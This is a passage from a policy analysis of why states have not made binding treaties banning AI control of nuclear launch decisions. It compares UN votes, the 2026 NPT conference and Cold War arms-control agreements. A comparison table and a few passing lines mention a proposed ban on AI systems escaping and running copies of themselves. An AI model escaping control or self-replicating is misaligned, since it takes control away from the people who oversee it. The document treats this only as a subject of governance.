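A vote on a different subject shows how much the sponsor can matter. In November 2026 Russia put a resolution on AI to the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The draft dealt with the role of AI in development, affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together, and supported its scientific panel and global dialogue on AI. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from Russian state media, adds that the draft opposed the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies and explicitly excluded military uses.

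The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions by the Russian count. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 abstentions, but it gives the same number for a vote on trade that day, so the 47 may belong to the trade vote. China, India, Brazil, Egypt and Iran were among those in favour, according to the Russian news site Nakanune.ru. The text was due to go to the full Assembly in December.

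Russia's resolution left out military AI, the most sensitive subject, but did far worse than the resolution on military AI had done a year earlier. Britain, Japan, Canada, Australia, Switzerland and Norway voted against Russia's resolution, though they had neither opposed the military one nor abstained on it. At least some of the opponents must therefore have changed their behaviour for some reason other than the subject.

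They gave mostly procedural reasons, and Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said so. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, complained that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive discussions had begun. Britain said that the text lacked consensus, which was true partly because of Britain's own vote. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, called such objections pretexts for delay.

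Russia had not been very consistent either. According to Xinhua's Chinese service, its representative told the Security Council in September that states should decide nationally how to keep AI under human control, and that international dialogue should rest on consensus. Two months later, Russia was satisfied with the support of fewer than half the participating delegations.

The content could also explain some of the votes. The United States leads in AI, so it has an obvious competitive reason to resist broader access to the technology and an end to monopoly. The race explanation could easily account for its vote, but it fits New Zealand and Paraguay much less well because neither has a lead to protect. They may have been following friendly states, or simply disliked voting for a Russian text while Russia was at war in Ukraine.

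A cleaner test would be for the Netherlands to submit the Russian draft word for word. If the Europeans voted for it, their objection had been to the sponsor. The vote alone is only suggestive, but it should make us more careful about assuming that states that refuse a proposal at the UN object to its content.

### Human control at the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty conference

A ban can also fail because it is part of a larger package. The Non-Proliferation Treaty conference works by consensus, so every party present must accept every paragraph of its final document. Even an uncontroversial sentence about AI would fail if a party rejected another paragraph. If a document has 45 paragraphs, each with an independent 98% chance of being acceptable to everyone, the whole document has only about a 40% chance of being adopted (0.98 to the 45th power).

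The 11th NPT Review Conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. The main cause was a paragraph saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) compares this to 2015 and 2022, when a single regional issue also caused the deadlock.

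Iran may not have been the only problem. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, said there were difficulties with more than one section and that he never put the document to a decision, so nobody formally blocked it. When the United States proposed keeping only the paragraphs on improving the review process, Russia and China objected. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) suggests that something else might have made the conference fail if Iran had not.

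The promise on AI and nuclear weapons had already been dropped, so the quarrel about Iran did not cause its loss.

Viet's first draft, on 6 May, called for human control over nuclear weapons at all times. The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026) reports that many states supported this, and that several wanted to add that human control must apply to decisions on using the weapons. That addition would have been very close to the decision ban. A later draft kept the wording on human control and called for measures to reduce the risks of AI.

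On 21 May, the day before the conference ended, Viet circulated a version that replaced all of this with a reference to "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" (Elbahtimy 2026, *One Day To Go*). The final draft did not restore the omitted text. If the quarrel over Iran had ended that afternoon, the parties would have adopted a document that did not mention human control.

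The clearest account is that the wording disappeared because Russia objected. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) reports that the Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea all backed some version of it. Cambodia said that no state could delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system. Russia called the reference unnecessary, and it disappeared. InDepthNews (2026) says that Russia alone had opposed it in the earlier drafts.

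Sethi and Samudra conclude more broadly that the nuclear-armed states want to keep human responsibility open as a bargaining chip. This goes somewhat beyond their evidence, which is one objection from Russia. It has some support, though, because Flatoff and Kimball describe the five nuclear powers working together to remove specific commitments from the text. The other four may have been happy to let Russia object for them. Viet was also trying to shorten the document. His draft of 21 May had 45 operative paragraphs, down from 93 in the previous one, and he may have cut some material simply to save space.

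The US delegate said at the end of the conference that the United States had been ready to accept the final draft (United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026)). That draft no longer contained the human-control wording, so we can't tell from the statement whether the United States would have accepted that wording. But the statement shows that the Trump administration will join a multilateral text on nuclear weapons when it likes the contents.

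Linkage explains the failure of the conference fairly well, but it hardly explains the loss of this promise. The consensus rule explains that loss better, since it let one objection outweigh the support of many states. Rivalry over AI does not seem to have played much of a part. The dispute with Iran was about bombs and inspections. Russia seems to have objected because it thought the promise redundant, or because it has long disliked discussing such matters in front of states without nuclear weapons. Suspecting that the race was a cause would require some sign that Russia was protecting a system it expected to need against a rival, or that it would have agreed if the United States had agreed first.

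Linkage can still lead a state to reject a harmless text in other cases. On the day it voted on Russia's AI draft, the Second Committee approved a resolution on sand and dust storms by 179 votes to 3. The United States could not support it because it mentioned meetings in Tehran.

### The Senate

The American constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so if all 100 vote, 34 can block it. A president who expects to lose, or to spend months winning, may decide that a low-cost ban isn't worth the effort. The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999, and the United States has never ratified it. But the country was still observing a moratorium on nuclear tests in May 2026, which shows that a state can keep to a limit for decades without making it binding.

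The Senate does not appear to be the main obstacle to the launch ban. If it were, we would expect a president to have wanted a treaty and failed to get the votes, but neither Biden nor Trump appears to have tried. Congress has also shown some sympathy for the rule by writing human control into the defence act for 2025. Senators who accept the rule as national policy might not accept it as a promise to China, but no such promise has been put to them.

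More importantly, the Senate can't explain how other states behaved. Thirty-four senators can block a treaty in the United States, but Xi and Putin don't face that obstacle. The Senate would be a good explanation if China had wanted a binding agreement and Washington had said that the Senate would never approve it, but there is no public sign that China asked for one.

Rivalry with China could also lead the Senate to reject a treaty. Senators might expect China to cheat and gain an advantage, and the two-thirds rule would then only make it easier for them to block the treaty. Their speeches in a real debate would help show their motives. A senator who feared China would talk about Chinese cheating, while one guarding the powers of Congress or the president would probably object to a similar treaty with Britain too.

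### Elections

The American votes on military AI are a rough test of how much a change of government matters. Biden's administration voted yes in 2024, and Trump's voted no in 2025. The United States and China were rivals in AI in both years, and Biden's administration was already restricting China's access to advanced chips when it voted yes, so the existence of the rivalry cannot by itself explain the change.

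The change of president seems a more likely cause than the change in the text, which had become slightly more demanding because it now included talks. In its explanation of vote, the United States objected to UN control of AI as such and referred to the Trump administration's policy on the subject.

A supporter of the race explanation could reply that rivalry matters when a government takes it seriously, and that Trump's administration takes it more seriously than Biden's did. If so, domestic politics is part of the explanation, since voters chose which view of the rivalry would prevail.

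The other votes don't look like a contest between the two leading AI powers either. China did not oppose the resolution in either year, while Russia and North Korea, neither of which is close to leading in AI, opposed it both times.

Elections have changed the American attitude to the UN far more than American policy on nuclear launch, where Trump has so far kept Biden's position. A change of president therefore explains why Washington might refuse to negotiate a launch ban at the UN, but not why it might reject the ban itself.

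### AI companies

Companies might also be holding governments back. Michael Klare, who reported on the 2025 votes for the Arms Control Association, thinks the American vote also reflected technology executives' claims that even mild international controls would threaten their work on advanced models. If so, companies can be expected to lobby only against rules that restrict what they sell. They have no obvious reason to oppose the launch ban, but they might resist a broad ban on self-replication because it could cover ordinary AI agents or automated research.

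Some executives' public statements conflicted with American policy, which suggests that their companies were not writing it. At the Security Council in September 2026, Amodei called for common standards for testing models and for international reporting of serious incidents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Kratsios rejected global governance at the same meeting.

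They are only two companies, and what an executive tells the Security Council may differ from what the company's lobbyists tell a senator. Lobbying records and drafts of official positions would be better evidence, and might also show whether rivalry was involved. Companies complain about the cost of complying with most regulation, but one that warns officials about losing to China is making the argument of the race explanation.

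### Why leaders prefer informal promises

In *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991), the political scientist Charles Lipson offers a broader reason for the missing treaties. He observes that governments often choose to cooperate without a treaty, mainly because they want to avoid a formal and visible pledge, avoid ratification, or be able to change the terms later, or because they are in a hurry.

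He thought that informal agreements could also settle serious matters. Kennedy and Khrushchev ended the Cuban missile crisis without a treaty, which would have been too slow and much too public. They kept part of the bargain secret, the removal of American missiles from Turkey.

Informal commitments are less credible than treaties. No court can force a great power to keep either, but a government that ratifies a treaty stakes more of its reputation on keeping it, which gives others more reason to believe it will. Governments therefore have to weigh a treaty's extra credibility against the extra trouble of making one.

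For the launch ban, Lipson's reasons seem to favour an informal promise. Ratification would be slow in Washington, and the technology is changing fast enough that officials might want to revise the terms. If neither side is tempted to automate the decision, neither needs the other's promise to be very credible. We would then expect leaders to affirm the principle in a sentence and go no further, which is what has happened.

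The unwritten understanding between Trump and Xi that Bessent described in late 2026 is too informal to define which decisions must stay in human hands. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that he agreed with the principle but that governments had to define those decisions. Otherwise, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

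The same preference shows in the Trump administration's domestic policy. On 29 September 2026, six days after Kratsios spoke at the Security Council, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

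Lipson wrote about agreements between states, so the accord is only an analogy, but several of his reasons apply to it. It needed no vote in Congress, the parties could agree on it quickly, and they can change or abandon it. It also shows that the administration will accept some limits on American AI companies, as long as they are American and voluntary.

The accord can also be read as a product of the race. Trump says he opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, and a voluntary accord is easy to drop if China gets too close. The flexibility Lipson describes is most valuable to a government watching a rival. If leaders prefer informal promises because of rivalry, they should be more willing to sign treaties with friendly states.

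The one piece of evidence on this is the 2022 joint paper on human control by Britain, France and the United States. The three are allies, and none of them was likely to worry about losing an AI race to the other two. So governments have left the promise on human control informal even when making it with allies.

That isn't decisive, because a treaty among the three would have bound them but not Russia or China. They might have signed one if Russia and China had been willing to join. But even in 2022, when all three supported the rule and had put their names to the wording, none of them seems to have proposed a treaty.

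## Comparing states, dates and earlier cheap bans

Comparing states, dates and earlier bans tests the explanations for the missing treaties better than looking at a single government or vote, where any of them can sound convincing. If rivalry over AI keeps states from agreeing, the leaders of the AI race should vote differently from other states, and governments should make fewer promises as the race speeds up. Rivals in earlier arms races should also have struggled to agree on bans that required them to give up almost nothing.

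### Nuclear weapons and AI leadership

The table sorts the votes on resolution 80/23, the General Assembly's demand for human control over nuclear command systems. The votes come from the United Nations' account of the meeting. Only the United States and China count as AI leaders here, because the race explanation is mostly about them.

| | In favour | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-armed, leading in AI | None | United States | China |
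| Nuclear-armed, not leading in AI | None | Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea | India, Pakistan |
| Not nuclear-armed, not leading in AI | 118 states | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic | 41 states |

Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against the resolution, compared with three of the 162 other states (under 2%). A state's place in the AI race predicts its vote much less well. Among the nuclear-armed states, one of the two AI leaders voted no, as did five of the seven others. France and Britain voted no, while China, which has far more at stake in the race, abstained. North Korea, which is hardly a contender in AI, also voted no.

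Two AI leaders are too few for a statistical test, and both have nuclear weapons, so we can't see how an AI leader without them would vote. Japan may come closest, with a large technology industry and no nuclear weapons. It abstained, but it relies on American nuclear protection.

It is also unsurprising that nuclear status predicts votes on the resolution, which makes most of its demands of nuclear-armed states. A supporter of the race explanation could say that these governments were worried about their nuclear rivals, whatever their own position in AI. That could be true of Britain, France, India and Pakistan, but it fits Israel less well, because its main enemies have no nuclear weapons. Israel has a simpler reason to vote no, since it has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons and the resolution asks nuclear-weapon states to publish policies on controlling theirs.

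Argentina may have been following the United States. On the same day, those two countries and Israel were the only three to oppose a resolution on a Middle East free of nuclear weapons.

The votes are therefore poor evidence for a race between the United States and China, though a broader military rivalry could still explain some of them.

### Why the supporters have no treaty

The 118 states that voted for the resolution don't need a nuclear power's permission to write a treaty. States without nuclear weapons have already written one that bans the weapons altogether. According to the United Nations, 95 states had signed it and 74 had become parties by October 2025, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

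A treaty on AI and nuclear launch among the 118 states would achieve even less, because nearly all of them have already promised, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, not to have nuclear weapons.

They could, however, write a launch treaty with a separate protocol for nuclear-armed states, much like the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which keeps nuclear weapons out of Latin America and the Caribbean. Anduiza (2026) alludes to that treaty in *Latin America's Long Game* as an answer "drafted in Mexico City nearly sixty years ago". One of the treaty's protocols commits nuclear powers not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members. All five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty eventually ratified that protocol. The Soviet Union was the last to do so, in 1979, twelve years after the treaty opened for signature.

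There is no sign that the 118 have tried this, and they may be busy with something they consider more urgent. Before the November 2026 talks on autonomous weapons, seven countries proposed opening negotiations on rules for them, according to América TeVé's *Naciones en la ONU sobre robots asesinos con IA acuerdan más diálogos*. Four of the seven, Mexico, Austria, Brazil and Ireland, had also sponsored resolution 80/23. Some of these weapons may already be in use, while nobody is known to be planning an AI launch system, so it would make sense for a small disarmament delegation to work on the weapons first.

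These states wrote the treaty banning nuclear weapons even though they expected the nuclear powers to ignore it. Rivalry could still matter indirectly if they expect the same of a protocol, but that expectation didn't stop them from writing the earlier treaty.

### Promises made while competition continued

The United States voted for the general resolution on military AI in 2024 and against it in 2025, and the change of president is a more likely reason than any change in the rivalry. The talks set up under the 2025 resolution took place in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026. Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes them as the first of their kind under UN auspices. They don't seem to have changed the American position, since PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports that the United States still said in the October debate that the UN was the wrong place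 to discuss "superintelligence in the military domain".

American promises about nuclear launch followed a different course. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed sweeping limits on China's access to advanced chips and published its policy of human control over nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi agreed on a statement about human control on 16 November 2024. Sixteen days later, Washington tightened its chip controls again. The next day China banned exports to the United States of several minerals used in electronics, but neither government withdrew from the statement.

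The Trump administration repeated the American commitment in May 2026, while saying publicly that it meant to stay ahead of China. China said in September that AI must remain under human control.

These dates show that competition over AI does not make all agreement impossible. They are still consistent with a more careful version of the race explanation, since rivals should be able to make a promise that requires neither side to give anything up.

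We can't learn from the dates why the promise never became a treaty. For that, we would need at least one year in which the two countries made such a promise binding. The United States and the Soviet Union provide better comparisons.

### Bans that rivals made binding

In the Seabed Treaty of 1971, states agreed not to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction on the ocean floor more than 12 miles from the coast. Neither superpower had deployed any there. Both had missile submarines, which were much harder to find than a fixed launcher.

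The Soviet Union had first proposed banning all military use of the seabed. The United States refused because it used listening devices on the ocean floor to track Soviet submarines. The two governments then agreed on a joint draft that left out the part the United States objected to. Smaller countries obtained some changes, and the General Assembly endorsed the treaty in December 1970 by 104 votes to 2.

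Nobody has trimmed the AI bans like this. Mexico's resolution and the Beijing scientists' red line both kept their costlier parts.

The Environmental Modification Convention of 1977 forbids using changes to the weather or other natural processes as a weapon. The United States had already tried this. From 1967 to 1972 its aircraft seeded clouds over Southeast Asia, hoping that heavier rain would make enemy supply routes impassable. The results were doubtful, and in July 1972 the United States renounced the hostile use of climate modification. In 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev agreed to hold talks, and in 1975 their governments submitted identical drafts of the convention.

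The convention applies only if the effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". Critics, including Mexico, thought this might permit smaller attacks. To make the terms less vague, the negotiators recorded that widespread meant several hundred square kilometres and that long-lasting meant months, or about a season. They settled on a rough threshold when they could have argued for years about what counts as changing the weather.

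The US Senate approved the convention in November 1979 by 98 votes to none. SALT II was before the same Senate but never came to a vote. Distrust of the Soviet Union was strong enough to endanger a treaty with real consequences, but it did not stop one that required the United States to give up almost nothing. The race explanation predicts this difference, which makes the lack of a launch treaty seem more surprising.

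Armies showed more interest in blinding lasers. Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross campaigned for a ban. The United States was developing a rifle-mounted laser, and a Chinese state company had offered a portable one for sale. The Pentagon long resisted a ban but reversed its policy in September 1995 and soon cancelled its rifle laser. Six weeks after the reversal, states adopted a protocol against lasers designed to cause permanent blindness.

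States adopted the protocol under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the same treaty under which they held the autonomous weapons talks in 2026. The convention works by consensus, so one objection could have stopped the protocol. That rule makes agreement harder, but states still reached one in this case.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also seemed to require little sacrifice, at least from the United States. Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because the United States could use its nuclear weapons to deter attacks. Britain had proposed a separate ban on biological weapons, and the superpowers agreed on a draft in 1971. The convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons but has no inspections. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the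 Soviet Union had a veto.

Soviet leaders valued the weapons much more. Within about two years of signing, they set up a network of supposedly civilian laboratories to hide a huge weapons programme, as Hoffman describes in *The Dead Hand*. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992.

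So a government can correctly judge that it would lose nothing it wants under a ban, yet misjudge how much its rival would lose. The United States gave up no weapon it wanted, but it accepted a promise that the Soviet Union was breaking on an enormous scale.

The same mistake is possible with AI and nuclear launch, because Russia may value an automated response more than the United States does. In that case, a sensible government might decide that a promise it can't verify isn't worth having.

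This case is an imperfect parallel because a hidden stock of anthrax can still be useful in a war, while a launch system can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it.

Cheating on one agreement did not stop states from making another. They adopted the protocol on blinding lasers only three years after Russia's admission, and it has no inspections either.

### How the AI bans compare

| Ban | What states gave up | Who promoted it | How others could check | Binding since |
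|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons on the seabed | An option neither superpower was using | United States and Soviet Union | Observation at sea, complaints to the Security Council | 1972 |
| Biological weapons | Weapons that only Washington considered dispensable | Britain, then both superpowers | Complaints to the Security Council | 1975 |
| Environmental warfare | A technique of doubtful value | United States and Soviet Union | Expert committee, complaints to the Security Council | 1978 |
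| Blinding lasers | A few weapons in development or on sale | Sweden and the Red Cross | No inspections | 1998 |
| AI deciding to launch nuclear weapons | An option almost nobody seems to want | Campaigners, and Mexico in a broader text | Little beyond published policy | Not binding |
| AI systems escaping and running copies | Nothing any developer wants | Scientists and campaigners | Laws, test results and incident reports | Not binding |

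In three of the four earlier cases, the two main rivals wrote or agreed on the draft. In the fourth, the United States dropped its opposition before the final negotiations. The United States and China have never presented a joint draft on either AI ban, which looks like the biggest difference from the earlier cases.

The United States and the Soviet Union also jointly chaired the main disarmament talks in Geneva until the late 1970s, so their diplomats were already meeting regularly and could add a minor treaty to the agenda. American and Chinese diplomats have had no comparable forum, and their AI dialogue began only in September 2026.

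Several other explanations do worse in this comparison. None of the earlier agreements gave its parties an automatic right to inspect each other's military sites, so difficult verification alone can't prevent a ban that requires states to give up little. States agreed to the convention on environmental warfare despite its vague wording. They also agreed to the Seabed Treaty, although it was highly redundant because neither side had placed the banned weapons on the seabed.

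The fear of setting a precedent also looks exaggerated. The parties to the Seabed Treaty promised to keep negotiating on how to prevent an arms race on the ocean floor. More than fifty years later, they have not agreed on any further ban there.

But these cases all succeeded, so they can't show how often such bans fail. In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly proposed a ban on radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Neither seemed interested in building them, so both would have given up little. Other countries wanted more from the negotiations, and Sweden argued for including attacks on nuclear power plants. There is still no treaty, for reasons that had little to do with the rivalry between the two superpowers.

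A fair comparison would need a list of every cheap ban that governments seriously proposed, including the forgotten ones. Without it, nobody can say whether the usual success rate is 80% or 20%.

It may also be too early to call the launch ban a failure. The United States renounced hostile climate modification nearly five years before the convention opened for signature. The gap was about two and a half years for biological weapons and six weeks for blinding lasers. The United States published its policy on human control in October 2022, so by December 2026 a little over four years had passed, which is slow but still shorter than the gap for climate modification.

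Relations between the rivals may also have been better in the 1970s. The seabed and environmental agreements came during détente, when both superpowers wanted visible signs of cooperation. A supporter of the race explanation can fairly say that American and Soviet leaders had a reason to sign symbolic treaties, and that American and Chinese leaders lack that reason. But the reason would concern the state of the relationship rather than what either side might lose in a race.

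### The A Coruña summit

The best evidence for the race explanation comes from a summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. About 1,200 people attended. Eighty-five countries were represented, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026), while Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, counts 80.

The governments considered a non-binding declaration whose 20 points included human oversight of AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and training. Ermert adds that militaries were to document their decisions so that they could later establish who was responsible. Only 35 countries signed, including Canada, Germany, France, Britain, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine. The United States and China did not sign.

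This was the third summit in the series, and support had fallen.

| Summit | Approximate number of endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 35 | No | No |

The pattern fits the race explanation very well. The texts became more concrete, military AI became more useful, and the two leading powers dropped out one after the other.

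People at the summit also described their problem in these terms. Brekelmans made his remark about the prisoner's dilemma there, and officials from several countries said they did not want to weaken their countries' competitive edge, though they also mentioned uncertainty about transatlantic alliances. But Brekelmans also said the race made it more urgent both to develop AI and to work on its responsible use, and that the two went "hand-in-hand".

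The list of signatories fits Brekelmans's account of a dilemma less well. His own country signed. So did Ukraine, which was fighting Russia and had strong reason to fear falling behind a rival, and South Korea, which faces a hostile, nuclear-armed neighbour. These governments evidently did not expect signing to put them at a disadvantage.

The states that signed may have thought that a non-binding declaration would not restrict them in practice. This is quite plausible, but then it would not have restricted the United States or China either, so those two must have had some other reason to refuse. They may have worried about what the declaration would lead to. The Trump administration's dislike of international rules could explain the American refusal, but not why China had already stayed out in 2024.

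The declaration also covered military AI in general, where limits can put a state at a disadvantage. Jeroen van der Vlugt, the Dutch defence ministry's chief information officer, said at the summit that even conventional systems no longer follow the rule that a human must trigger a weapon. Denise Garcia, who served on an expert commission linked to the summits, wanted a red line against using AI in decisions to deploy nuclear weapons. A general could agree with van der Vlugt about drones and with Garcia about nuclear weapons.

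### Costly limits on autonomous weapons

The race explanation works best for weapons that armies want, as it should if it is right. When the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in November 2026, around 100 countries supported regulating weapons that work with little or no human oversight. The United States, Russia and Israel, all large arms producers, opposed this, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). Activists said that Russia and the United States wanted more freedom to develop such weapons.

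Several formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to procedural rules, and negotiators worked past 4 a.m. on the last night. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the final text left open whether the accord planned for 2028 would be binding.

The positions were similar a year earlier, when the General Assembly voted on a resolution encouraging work on autonomous weapons. According to the United Nations, it passed by 164 votes to 6, with the United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea among the opponents and China abstaining. Britain and France neither opposed it nor abstained. Both had opposed resolution 80/23, although their armies have much more to gain from autonomous weapons than from handing nuclear decisions to a computer. The resolution on autonomous weapons asked for little beyond further work, so this doesn't prove they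 would accept a ban.

Even so, the ban on autonomous weapons has got further than the bans that would require states to give up less. It has a negotiating forum, a working group and a deadline, though campaigners find them disappointing. Neither the launch ban nor the self-replication ban has any of these. The race explanation predicts that, other things being equal, bans should advance faster when states have less to give up.

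Other things are not equal, because many more governments fear autonomous weapons than fear an AI system launching nuclear missiles. Those governments are willing to spend years negotiating a ban that might protect their soldiers and civilians. The arms producers probably resist such a ban because they fear losing an advantage, while a lack of interest may explain why nobody has started talks on the launch ban.

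### Rivalry through distrust and fear of precedent

A more flexible version of the race explanation also covers bans that are not themselves burdensome. Rivals may distrust each other's promises, or fear that one harmless limit will lead to others that hurt them. Either could stop a ban that both sides would be happy to obey.

Analysts have found some support for this in the votes on resolution 80/23. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) argues that intensifying rivalries give nuclear-armed states more reason than ever to use AI in nuclear command and control, and that the major nuclear powers opposed the resolution to avoid future commitments that could limit them. It reproduces a comparison by Alice Saltini in which American, Chinese and Russian sources express interest in AI for early warning and for supporting commanders. A government with such plans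 might reasonably worry that a rule about launch decisions would be extended to warning systems. Mennesson and Harjani similarly think the nuclear powers wanted to guard against the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create.

This is the most persuasive form of the race explanation, because it can explain the absence of a treaty even if launch decisions are not part of the AI race. It can also reasonably account for the Cold War cases, because negotiators could keep a rule about the seabed separate from one about submarines, whereas the same software might serve a warning system, an adviser and a launch system.

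The evidence that distrust prevented these bans is weaker. The United States distrusted the Soviet Union in the 1970s at least as much as it distrusts China now, and still signed agreements with it. Distrust also can't explain why the allies behind the 2022 promise left it informal. Biden and Xi agreed on a single sentence that neither can check, whereas if distrust were the main obstacle, we would expect rivals to prefer promises they can check.

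A defender of the race explanation could reply that the two leaders were willing to issue the sentence because it bound them to so little. That may well be right, but it shows how easily people can use rivalry to explain any outcome.

| What happened | How rivalry can explain it | How rivalry could have explained the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi affirmed human control | Each wanted to reassure a dangerous rival | Neither trusted the other's word |
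| France and Britain opposed resolution 80/23 | They did not want limits while Russia pressed on | They hoped to embarrass Russia by voting yes |
| China abstained | It wanted to keep its options open while catching up | It voted yes to slow down the United States |
| Ukraine signed in A Coruña | It wanted rules that might restrain Russia | It could not afford any limits in a war |

Each entry is believable, and some are probably true. But together they could fit almost any list of votes, so the votes can't support this version of the explanation. For votes to count as evidence, a supporter has to say beforehand what rivalry would prevent.

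To test whether fear of precedent explains the refusals, a government could propose a launch ban that expires after ten years, creates no UN body or further talks, and explicitly excludes warning and advisory systems. A state that only feared what might follow should be much more willing to sign this than Mexico's text. If the nuclear powers rejected it just as firmly, fear of precedent would be a poor explanation. It would be a fairly good one if they signed this text but refused Mexico's, though that wouldn't show that the precedent they feared had to do with losing a race.

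The best test of the distrust explanation would be a change in the relationship between the United States and China. Suppose their new dialogue went well and they trusted each other enough to agree to give up a real advantage, for example by limiting the computing power that companies may use to train a model. If they still left the launch ban as one sentence from 2024, distrust could not be the reason, and it would be more likely that neither government thought a treaty was worth the trouble.
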